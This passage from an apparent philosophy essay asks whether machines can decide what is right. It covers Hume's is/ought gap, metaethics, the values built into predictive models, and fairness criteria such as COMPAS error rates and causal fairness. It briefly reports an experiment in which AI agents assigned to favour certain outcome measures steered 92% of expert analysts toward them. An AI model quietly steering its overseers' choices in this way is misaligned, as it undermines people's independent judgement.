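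The first step needs extra premises, such as that Jones speaks English and isn't joking or acting in a play, but Searle takes these to be matters of fact. He argues that the later steps are true by definition, because promising is placing oneself under an obligation, and people ought to do what they are obliged to do, other things being equal. Searle admits that deciding whether other things are equal often takes an evaluation, but he thinks it doesn't have to, because sometimes nobody has a reason against paying.

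The standard reply came the same year from Antony Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*. Flew distinguished reporting how a group uses a word from using the word as a participant in the group's practice. An atheist can tell whom a believer would call an infidel without agreeing that there is anything wrong with infidels. Similarly, an observer can report that Jones did what people here call promising. To conclude that Jones really ought to pay, the observer must also accept the institution of promising, and that acceptance is not one of the facts in the first line. Searle had anticipated a similar objection and answered that his own argument, taken literally, is still valid even if a parallel argument can be made about what the locals believe.

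Flew's reply seems to me the stronger one for allocation. A hospital's waiting list is an institution too, and within it one can argue that Ana is entitled to the kidney because she joined first. A computer could check this quickly. But the surgeon who wants to save the most years doubts whether the hospital should use a waiting list at all, which Searle himself calls an external question about an institution. Other things are also not equal here, because Ben's extra years are a reason against following the list.

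### Why a gap in logic may not be a gap in the world

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness lies outside the world that science studies. His reasoning is now called the open question argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives a modern version. Anyone who understands the question "Given that he is a bachelor, is he unmarried?" knows the answer, so the question is closed. But a person can fully understand "Given that this is pleasant, is it good?" and still be unsure of the answer. The same is true of "Given that this allocation saves the most years, is it good?" Moore thought that every such question would stay open, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

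Moore's test detects only what is true by definition. Water was H₂O in 1700, but people could understand the word "water" without knowing that. Other critics reply that a definition of "good" could be correct without being obvious. According to the Encyclopedia, most philosophers now think that Moore refuted the claim that moral words mean the same as descriptive ones, but not the claim that moral facts are natural facts. Tristram McPherson (2015) reports in *Open question argument* that Moore's most influential defenders now argue instead that naturalists struggle to explain the part ethical concepts play in deliberation. Someone may learn that an allocation has a certain natural property and still need to decide what to do about it.

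Water also shows that one statement may not follow logically from another even when both describe the same fact. "The glass contains water" follows from "the glass contains H₂O" only with the further premise that water is H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Similarly, if rightness turned out to be some natural property, we would need the further premise that rightness is that property to draw a moral conclusion from natural facts. Pigden would count this premise as moral, so Hume's thesis would still hold even though moral facts were natural facts.

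Another instance of Russell's theorem is that no statements about the past entail a statement about the future, with exceptions like those for "ought". Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, observes that nobody takes this to show that there are no facts about the future. Records of past patients do not entail the prediction in the surgeon's table that Ben will live another 13 years. Doctors and computers make such predictions by assuming that new patients will resemble old ones.

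Most philosophers also accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way as well. If it is right to give this kidney to Ben, then it is right in any situation exactly like this one. In that sense the complete facts would settle who should get the kidney, even though nobody could deduce the answer from them. (A few philosophers, including Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, deny that this holds with the strongest kind of necessity.)

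### Four views of what there is to find out

Whether a machine could discover what is right depends partly on what rightness is. *Moral naturalists* hold that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes and that people can investigate them by broadly scientific methods. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, argues that facts about what is valuable can help explain causally what people believe and do. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but he is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want. Lonnie can be wrong about this, and a doctor can find it out. Railton then builds an account of moral rightness on what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally. Someone who thinks the worst off should count for more will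 ask why they should accept that account, and it isn't enough to reply that the definition is useful.

The Cornell realists are naturalists who do not try to define moral words in other terms. Nicholas Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, argues that moral words can refer to natural properties even if they cannot be defined this way. The evidence for these properties is that they explain things. In Sturgeon's best-known example, Hitler's evil helps explain both what Hitler did and why people condemn him. Berit Brogaard and Michael Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, reject the Cornell view, which they describe as the claim that moral properties are natural kinds that causally regulate how people use moral words. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object to the view by imagining a distant population in which a different property regulates the use of the word "right". If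 its members call an act right and we call it wrong, we seem to disagree, but the Cornell view implies that we are merely talking about different things.

If naturalists are right, a machine could investigate values much as it investigates causes. The claim that machines cannot choose ends would then weaken to the claim that they have not yet found out which ends are good. A machine would still need a starting point. Cornell realists start with the moral beliefs people already hold and test them against one another and the evidence, and a machine would presumably have to do the same.

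*Non-naturalists* agree that there are moral facts but think they are a separate kind of fact. David Enoch, one of their leading defenders, says that natural and normative properties are "just too different" to be the same. Non-naturalists usually say that people learn moral facts through intuition and reflection, and many compare this with knowledge of mathematics. That comparison gives little reason to exclude machines, because computers do a great deal of mathematics without any obvious faculty of intuition. But a machine might get stuck where the comparison is weaker, since mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, while the surgeon who counts years and the surgeon who follows the queue disagree about something close to an axiom.

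For *expressivists*, to call an allocation right is mainly to express an attitude or a plan. R. M. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, held a forerunner of this view, on which moral language prescribes what to do. Discussing whether to sack a clerk who is often late, he wrote that he is deciding "between the two sets of effects". A causal model can describe both sets, but the moral judgement lies in preferring one. On this view, neither machines nor people can discover what is right in the way they discover causes, but it remains to ask whether a machine can have the attitudes that moral words express. Perhaps it can if an attitude is just a state that guides action in a certain way, but not if an attitude requires feeling. Pigden's hedgehog example suggests that the gap between "is" and "ought" is weaker evidence for expressivism than it once seemed, since statements about hedgehogs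 have a similar gap and are factual.

*Constructivists* think that moral truths result from a suitable procedure, such as an agreement that people would reach under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, and T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. A machine might be able to work out what imaginary people would agree to, but somebody must first decide what those people know and how cautious they are. In the Kenyan study, the level of caution greatly affected who got the grants. If the procedure requires real people to agree, a machine can predict the outcome, but its prediction does not count as their agreement.

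### The objection that the argument proves too much

Pigden's and Russell's theorems apply to arguments, whoever makes them. If a surgeon knew the four life expectancies but valued nothing, neither she nor a computer with the same figures could conclude that she ought to operate on Ben. Real surgeons already believe that early death is bad and that patients have claims on them, and they reason from those beliefs together with the figures. If the gap showed that machines cannot reach conclusions about what ought to be done, it would show the same about people. People do reach such conclusions, so the gap does not show that machines cannot.

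Like people, a machine can start from a value judgement. If a programmer gives it the surgeon's table and the premise that the kidney ought to go to the patient who would gain the most years, it can validly conclude that the kidney ought to go to Ben. Nobody has to write the premise out by hand, because a language model picks up many human value judgements from its training text, though we can learn how well it reasons from them only by experiment. Some values may also enter with the figures, if causal models already contain value judgements.

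The objection that the machine's values are borrowed applies to the surgeon too. She got hers from her parents, her teachers and her profession, and perhaps some from evolution, and she did not deduce them from value-free facts either. She can reflect on them and change her mind. But if she gave up the waiting list because richer patients get onto it sooner, she would be relying on another value, fairness, to correct the first. A program with several values could, in principle, do the same.

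Hume offers a more promising way to separate people from machines. If people acquire moral ideas only by feeling approval and disapproval, then a machine that feels nothing lacks the source of those ideas. But this is a claim about psychology, and we would need a further argument to show that it matters for the machine's answers. On a reading of Hume proposed by J. L. Mackie, to call a trait good is to say that it would cause approval in a suitable observer. That is a causal claim, and a machine might predict the approval without feeling it, much as a colour-blind person with a light meter can learn which tiles other people see as red. This method would be least useful where suitable observers disagree, as they may well about Ana and Ben.

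The objection doesn't affect James Moor's case for leaving basic goals to humans, because his case never relied on a logical gap between facts and what ought to be done. Patients can also ask who made total years the program's goal, and why they should accept it. They could ask the same of a hospital board that chose that goal without a computer.

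## Do causal and predictive models already contain value judgements?

Before anyone could fill in the surgeon's table of life expectancies, somebody had to choose to count years of life instead of, for example, years free of dialysis, and to decide how good the evidence for a number must be. If values enter a model in these ways, the five-step argument separates facts from values in the wrong place, because the causal model in step 1 already contains some of the normative judgements that the later steps treat as missing.

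### Cost or need

The best-known example concerns a target variable, the measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one. They compared its scores with the health records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. Without using race, the algorithm predicted what each patient would cost in the coming year, and its developers treated cost as a stand-in for need.

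The score predicted cost well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because poverty, distrust and discrimination meant that some got less care. Any accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate how sick Black patients were.

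To estimate the effect on access, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the target variable had a smaller effect. The team trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

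| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing the prediction target to a combination of cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

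Using cost to measure need was largely a factual mistake, which was discovered by checking data. But a health system that mainly wanted to save money could have defended the same target, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme existed partly to reduce costs. Counting chronic conditions also involves a judgement, because it gives a mild thyroid problem as much weight as heart failure. Accuracy tests could not have settled which target to use, because they only measure how well a model predicts the target it was given.

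Developers often choose targets for more practical reasons. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, cheap to obtain and usable elsewhere. They sometimes replaced a target that proved too hard to predict. A company looking for "good" employees may likewise settle on those who are rarely late, because it has records of lateness. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, this can disadvantage immigrants if they tend to live further from work, even if they do the job better.

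Disagreement about what to measure does not always come from values. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI coding agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in the measures they chose. The data allowed more than one measure, and nothing suggests that the agents had different values.

### Risk with help or without it

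People who agree on which outcome to predict may still need to decide under which circumstances to predict it. In an invented example, a child-welfare hotline receives calls about 100 similar children. It investigates 80 families and offers them services, and 8 of those children are reported again within six months. It takes no action on the other 20, and 10 of them are reported again. The recorded risk is 18%, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without help is 50%. The agency needs the 18% figure to plan next year's workload, while a worker deciding whether to act on a call needs the 50% figure. If she relied on a model trained on all the records, she would underestimate the danger of not acting, because the help lowered the recorded risk.

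Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models account for this problem. They collected 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models asked to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. When the prompt gave only the setting and a description of the data, the six models tested in August 2026 never wrote child-welfare or healthcare code that predicted what would happen to people without help. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of job-training responses. The job-training rate may be higher because that well-known dataset was in their training data.

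The newer models could do the necessary statistics, but they needed a statement of purpose, which no dataset contains. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how past decisions affected the outcomes and how people would use the predictions, over 99% of their responses were right. Without that explanation, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the text but did not fix it in the code.

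### What a model holds fixed

A causal model also has to leave things out. Some omissions are errors regardless of anyone's values, such as ignoring that doctors pick healthier patients for transplants.

Other omissions depend on what people are willing to change. In *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, Georgie Statham (2018) studied the debate over renewable energy. She argues that people's normative commitments affect which variables they hold fixed and so push into the background of their causal models. Someone who thinks nobody should interfere with a variable has little reason to include its other possible values. Likewise, an analyst who takes the number of donor kidneys as given will model how different waiting-list rules affect deaths. One who thinks the state may presume consent to donation will include the supply of kidneys as a variable that policy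 can change, and may find that supply affects deaths more than the rules do.

Combining the two analysts' diagrams into one larger model would remove much of the disagreement about causes, but, as Statham notes, people would still disagree about how to value quantities such as harm to the environment and to health. The smaller models can also both be correct, because they answer different questions. Values influenced which question each analyst asked, but not whether the answers are true.

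In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives an example of harm from a seemingly neutral preference for simplicity. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with one recommended dose for both sexes, after trials that ignored average differences between their metabolisms. Two decades later, researchers found that women were receiving nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson builds on Helen Longino's argument that scientific virtues such as simplicity can carry social values. In this case, the simple model was based on men as the standard patient. A model with separate doses would have been both more accurate and fairer, so fairness and truth did not conflict here, but somebody still had to decide which differences were worth looking for.

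### Naming the cause

Suppose Ben dies because the surgeon gave the kidney to Ana. He would also have lived if his own kidneys had not failed, if more people had donated, or if the hospital had not lost his referral letter for a year. A full causal model can include all of these causes. But if asked for "the" cause of his death, most people will probably name the lost letter, because somebody did something wrong in losing it.

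Philosophers call such claims judgements of actual causation, and many now think that norms properly influence them. Statham cites work by Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe which found that people prefer to name departures from the norm as causes even when the outcome is good and there is nobody to blame. This counts against the objection that people are confusing causation with blame, although experiments show that blame also affects these judgements.

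This affects reports more than forecasts. The surgeon can compare the two operations without singling out one cause. A ministry that reads "lost referrals caused 40 deaths" will probably respond differently from one that reads "a shortage of donors caused 40 deaths", even if both sentences describe the same 40 deaths.

### How sure is sure enough?

Defenders of value-free science can accept much of this. They say that values help scientists choose their questions, but should stay out of the reasoning that leads from evidence to conclusions. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that values cannot be kept out of this reasoning. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never completely proves, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that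 a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians often use a 5% significance level, but there is "nothing sacred" about it, according to a textbook that Rudner quotes.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. As Gabbrielle Johnson explains his position, they should assign each hypothesis a probability and leave the decisions to others. The surgeon's model would then estimate Ben's chance of living another ten years with the kidney at, say, 70%, and the hospital board would decide whether that was high enough.

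Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which again requires a decision about the evidence. Jeffrey's defenders answer that someone can have a degree of confidence without accepting a hypothesis. That seems right for an ideal reasoner whose confidence follows automatically from the evidence. Scientists don't reason this way. Johnson suggests that computers may come closer to this ideal, although people still make many choices when they build the model that produces the probability.

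In 2000, Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument under the name of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when evidence does not guarantee a conclusion. In her best-known example, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats had to classify slides of rat livers, some of which were borderline. Counting too many as tumours could lead to needless regulation, while counting too few could endanger the public. The pathologists make this choice before anyone calculates a probability, so reporting the probability does not avoid it. Douglas also argues that scientists' authority gives them a duty to consider what will happen if people act on their mistakes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that support among philosophers for value-free science seems to have declined since then.

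In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She distinguishes private from public decisions, arguing that advisers may not choose how confident they are privately, but they do choose what to tell a minister.

Jeffrey's advice is still good, within limits. A board can apply its own standard to a reported probability of 70%, but it cannot recover that probability from the word "suitable". Pathologists can also report two counts, one with the borderline slides and one without. With such reports, experts make fewer value judgements on other people's behalf, but the reports cannot cover every choice, and somebody eventually has to act. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about research on how well algorithms predict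 people's lives. Governments may miss a chance to improve their policies if researchers wrongly conclude that the algorithms predict badly, and may misallocate public money if researchers wrongly conclude that they predict well.

### When a missed case costs ten times a false alarm

Mistakes also come in different kinds. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for kidney disease and calls some of them back for tests. A model gives 100 people a 60% chance of having the disease, 200 people a 20% chance and 700 people a 2% chance. Suppose these probabilities are exactly right and the clinic considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm.

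If a person's probability is p, calling them back has an expected loss of 1 − p, the chance of a false alarm. Not calling them back has an expected loss of 10p. The clinic should therefore call them back if 10p is greater than 1 − p, that is, if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

| Who gets called back | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost if both mistakes are equally bad | Total cost if a missed case is ten times as bad |
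|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 60% group | 54 | 40 | 94 | 580 |
| The 60% and 20% groups | 14 | 200 | 214 | 340 |
| Everyone | 0 | 886 | 886 | 886 |

The best policy differs between the first and second rows, although every probability is the same. Medical facts affect the ratio, because a late diagnosis may do more or less harm. But someone still has to weigh that harm to a few people against the worry and wasted time of many healthy ones.

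This argument is weaker when the supply of a good is fixed. If the clinic can test exactly 100 people, it should call the 100 at highest risk whether the ratio is one or ten, as long as each kind of mistake is equally bad for everyone. Value judgements are still needed to set the budget and to decide whether a mistake is worse for some people than for others. In the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, Johnson interprets those who object most to false alarms about Black defendants as arguing that these mistakes are especially bad.

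Values can also affect the forecast itself. Developers train a model by minimising a loss function, which measures how bad its errors are. Suppose that three earlier patients just like Ben lived for 2, 3 and 16 years. A model that minimises squared errors will predict the mean, 7 years, for Ben, while one that minimises absolute errors will predict the median, 3 years. Johnson argues that a loss function should reflect the real consequences of mistakes. People can measure these in several ways, so choosing a loss function involves values. Here, too, the surgeon would do better with the full range of outcomes than with a single number.

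### Words that describe and judge

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that some descriptive words, such as "cruel", also express value judgements. A historian who calls an emperor cruel both describes his behaviour and criticises him. R. M. Hare and others had tried to split such words into a description and a separate evaluation. Putnam replied that nobody can state the descriptive part on its own. "Causing great suffering" is not an adequate description of cruelty, because surgeons before anaesthesia caused great suffering without being cruel, and people can be very cruel without causing obvious pain. One has to understand what is bad about cruelty to apply the word to new cases.

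"Deprived" is a similar word. The Kenyan grant study defined it by predicted consumption, and a computer can apply that definition without making a value judgement. But in ordinary use, a deprived person lacks something that people ought to have, and a hermit who is content to own very little may not be deprived. Policymakers who read that a programme misses "the most deprived" are likely to understand the word in its ordinary sense. Researchers can avoid this by writing "those with the lowest predicted consumption", but an agency that wants to help people who are deprived in the ordinary sense must decide what everyone ought to have.

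Putnam's examples do not refute Hume's thesis that no "ought" follows from facts alone. If "the emperor was cruel" implies that he acted wrongly, the statement is already partly a moral premise. Putnam accepted that it is often useful to distinguish facts from values, but he denied that every statement is either purely factual or purely evaluative, and that values are merely subjective.

### Who makes the choices inside the model

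Gabbrielle Johnson concludes that the algorithms we use to make decisions about people cannot be value-free, even in principle. The examples support this if it means that building such an algorithm requires value judgements, but they do not show that its predictions are true only relative to somebody's values. Once people have settled what to predict, under which circumstances and for how long (a choice that has mattered in Britain's scheme for allocating livers), Ben will either live that long or he won't.

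The objection therefore strengthens the claim that causal facts do not supply a ranking. Someone who says that a model ranked the patients without any value judgement has overlooked those made by the people who built it. But the objection does not support the claim that a human must make these judgements. A language model makes one, well or badly, when it picks a target variable. A doctor who forecasts from experience also has to decide what to look for and how sure to be.

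It does undermine a common division of labour, in which experts supply the facts and then a board, a doctor or the public adds the values, because many of the values may already be in place by then. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had some discretion over which patients to enrol, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, but the doctors' discretion evidently did little to correct for a target that somebody else had chosen.

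Johnson proposes ethics boards for machine learning, like those that review research on human subjects. Such a board wouldn't make much difference unless it saw the target variable before the developers trained the model. It would also need some independence from the software that helps to build the model. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents particular outcome measures to favour. The expert analysts working with the agents were free to choose other measures, but 92% chose the one their agent favoured.

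## Can a formula or a causal diagram say what is fair?

Computer scientists have proposed many fairness criteria, mathematical conditions that a decision rule must meet to count as fair. If one were correct, a computer could check any allocation against it, and at least one value judgement would become a calculation. The older criteria compare a rule's error rates for different groups. Newer ones use causal diagrams to test whether a person's race or sex affected the decision.

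### The dispute over COMPAS

American judges use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, in decisions such as whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the program was right about equally often for Black and white defendants (63% and 59%), but had given a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23% of the white ones. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a data error that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%, but correcting it hardly changed these error rates.

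Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong rates. According to Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Northpointe and several academics considered a score fair if it implied the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS roughly met this standard. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who used the scores, but that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

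No adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides, as an invented example shows. Two groups have 100 defendants each, and a program flags some of them as high risk. In both groups, it flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will reoffend, and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend, but flagged | 10 | 4 |
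| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False alarm rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The false alarm rate is the share of people flagged among those who will not reoffend. To see why it differs, let p be the share of a group who will reoffend (the base rate), t the share of those people whom the program flags, and v the share of flags that are right. A group of N people has t × p × N correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and the wrong ones all fall on the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend. Therefore:

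false alarm rate = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

With t and v at 0.8, the first two terms multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The last term is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, which gives 20% and 5%.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in her analysis of the dispute. If two groups have the same t and v but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for programs that give each person a probability instead of a flag. The only exceptions to their theorem are perfect prediction and equal base rates.

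A programmer could still equalise the false alarm rates by flagging 12 more people in the second group who will not reoffend. But then half the flags in that group would be wrong, and a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret a flag.

### Are these criteria about fairness at all?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most such criteria are not conditions of fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. We can describe the two groups of defendants in the same way. In the first room, 50 people hold coins that land heads 80% of the time and 50 hold coins that land heads 20% of the time. In the second, 20 people hold 80% coins and 80 hold 5% coins. A program reads the biases and predicts heads for every 80% coin. On average, it will produce exactly the numbers in the table, including the unequal false alarm rates. But it ignores which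 room people are in, treats everyone with the same kind of coin alike, and predicts as well as anything could, so it is hard to see how it is unfair to anyone.

Hedden keeps one criterion, calibration within groups. In every group, 70% of the people given a 70% risk should turn out positive. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains his reasoning, the same score would be different evidence for different groups. But calibration is clearly not enough for fairness. Suppose a program gave everyone their room's average, 50% in the first room and 20% in the second, and flagged anyone at 50% or above. It would be calibrated, but it would flag a person with an 80% coin in the first room and not in the second. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) describes a weaker condition, related to calibration, that is compatible with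 equal error rates in some nontrivial cases. That reduces the mathematical conflict, but somebody would still have to explain why meeting the weaker condition makes a program fair.

Critics also object to Hedden's use of coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that says morally different types of prediction need different criteria. Unlike a coin, a defendant may be at high risk because of how other people have treated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who think that past injustice gives us a reason to care when a model works less well for the people who suffered it. How the score is used also matters. Someone jailed because of a false alarm has a grievance, but someone given free job training because of one probably does not. Hedden's example still shows that unequal false alarm rates do not prove unfairness,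 so anyone who relies on them needs to say what else is wrong.

Ben Green accepts the theorems but thinks they seem so troubling only because people have framed the problem too narrowly. He imagines a risk score that is never wrong. It would satisfy both ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's, but courts using it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants, because discrimination has left many Black Americans in circumstances that make crime more likely. Green therefore wants reformers to look at what happens before and after the score. They could reduce the inequalities that cause base rates to differ, and they could stop responding to high scores with detention.

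This is good advice for a legislature, and it explains why a program that met both criteria would still not be enough for justice. It helps less with decisions that cannot wait. A judge has to rule on this week's defendants while the base rates still differ, and a surgeon with one kidney to transplant cannot end the organ shortage before she operates.

### The same diagram, fair and unfair

Statistical criteria also don't show how a gap between groups came about. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when there was a 14% gap in admission rates in favour of men. Women and men tended to apply to different departments, so the gap could have come from those choices as well as from discrimination by the people who selected applicants. The causal diagram has an arrow from sex to department,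 another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission.

The arithmetic is easier to follow for an invented college with a gap of the same size. Its humanities department admits 20% of applicants and its science department 48%, and each rate is the same for men and women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to humanities | 75 (15 get in) | 25 (5 get in) |
| Apply to sciences | 25 (12 get in) | 75 (36 get in) |
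| Total who get in | 27 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

At a hypothetical second college, women and men apply to the same departments in equal numbers, but each department admits 27% of the women and 41% of the men. The overall rates are the same as at the first college, but most people would judge the second much more harshly. We could tell the two apart by comparing admission rates within departments. But to interpret that comparison as the direct effect of sex, we have to make the causal assumption that no hidden factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in.

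The strictest causal criterion is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. The idea is that a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from group membership changed as well. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it for decisions as:

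E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

X is what the college knows about an applicant, here their sex and department. D is 1 if they get in and 0 if they do not, D(a′) is what D would have been if their sex had been a′, and E is the average. The first college fails this test. It admits 20% of the 75 women who apply to humanities. If these women had been men, at most 25 of them would have applied there, because only 25 men in 100 do. The other 50 or more would have applied to the sciences, so at least 39% of the 75 would have got in.

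Many people think this criterion is too strict, because sex may influence admission in ways they find acceptable. They can instead use a path-specific effect, which is the part of a cause's influence that travels along chosen arrows of the diagram. To calculate one for the women at the first college, we change their sex to male along the chosen arrows only and leave everything else as it was.

- Along the direct arrow, the departments now treat the women as men, but the women apply where they did before. There are still 27 who get in, so the effect is zero.
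- Along the path through department, the women apply where men would, but the departments still treat them as women. Now 41 get in, so the effect is 14 points.

Path-specific fairness requires the effect of sex along every forbidden path to be zero. In symbols, E[D(Π) | W] = E[D | W], where D(Π) is the decision after changing sex only along the forbidden paths Π, and W is whatever the analyst uses to group the applicants. With the same data and the same diagram, the college is fair if Π contains only the direct arrow, but unfair if Π also contains the path through department.

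A person who allows the path through department may say that the applicants chose freely and the college respected their choices. Someone who forbids it may say that schools steered girls away from mathematics, or that the college funds too few places in the subjects women prefer. Researchers could investigate the schools and add them to the diagram between sex and department. This would be worthwhile, because the first person's defence is much weaker if the choices were not free. But the two might then disagree about whether a college has to make up for what schools did, and adding another arrow to the diagram would not resolve that disagreement.

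American law allows the same disagreement. As Plečko and Bareinboim explain, a rule that never mentions sex can still be unlawful if it puts women at a disadvantage, but an employer may defend it as a "business necessity". An employer who does so is asking the court to allow a path in the diagram from sex to the outcome.

### When a causal criterion leads to a lottery

Forbidding a path can have surprising results. Suppose that some of the women who applied to humanities at the first college would still have applied there if they had been men. Counterfactual fairness then requires the college to admit everyone at the same rate, whatever their sex or department. With 68 places for 200 applicants, that rate is 34%.

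The proof starts with the kind of applicant who has the highest admission rate, say men in the sciences. Under the criterion, their rate must equal the average rate of the women they might have been. None of those women can have a higher rate, so they must all have the same rate as the men. The same reasoning then applies to the men those women might have been, and repeating it extends the result to everybody.

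This college could comply by moving places from the sciences to the humanities, which might be a good idea. Complying sensibly would be harder if the college used test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affects their educational opportunities, which in turn affect their preparation and their test scores. The admissions committee sees only race and score. It wants to allow race to influence decisions through preparation, but not through the direct effect of opportunities on scores, for instance through coaching. The criterion forces a lottery because the score reflects both preparation and coaching, and the committee cannot separate them. If the committee also knew the applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could also comply by admitting people by age alone.

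This result applies only when the analyst groups applicants by everything the committee knows, and some versions of the criterion do not group them this way. It also assumes that an applicant with a given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. If race shifted every score by the same number of points, the committee could meet the criterion by using cut-offs that differed by that number. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a shift would be unusual.

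They also prove a broader theorem covering causal criteria that do not lead to a lottery. One of these, counterfactual equalised odds, requires the college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The best policies have one cut-off per race. Once the committee has set these cut-offs to equalise admission among those who would graduate, within the number of places available, it has nothing left to adjust, and only a coincidence would equalise admission among the rest. So for almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies the criterion is *strongly Pareto dominated*, which means that every stakeholder in a certain class would prefer another policy that stays within the number of places. In the simulation, the other policy produced more graduates and a more diverse student body.

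Some applicants would do better under a lottery than under any other rule, so the theorem does not prove that causal fairness leaves every racial group worse off. It applies to stakeholders who agree on which applicants of each race are the most valuable to admit and differ only in how much they value diversity. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to let coaching influence a decision is not one of these stakeholders, and might accept fewer graduates to avoid this. A less demanding causal criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, can be compatible with the best policies, although it fails in some common situations. The theorem most weakens the case for favouring a causal criterion as a way to help disadvantaged applicants, since the criterion may harm them instead.

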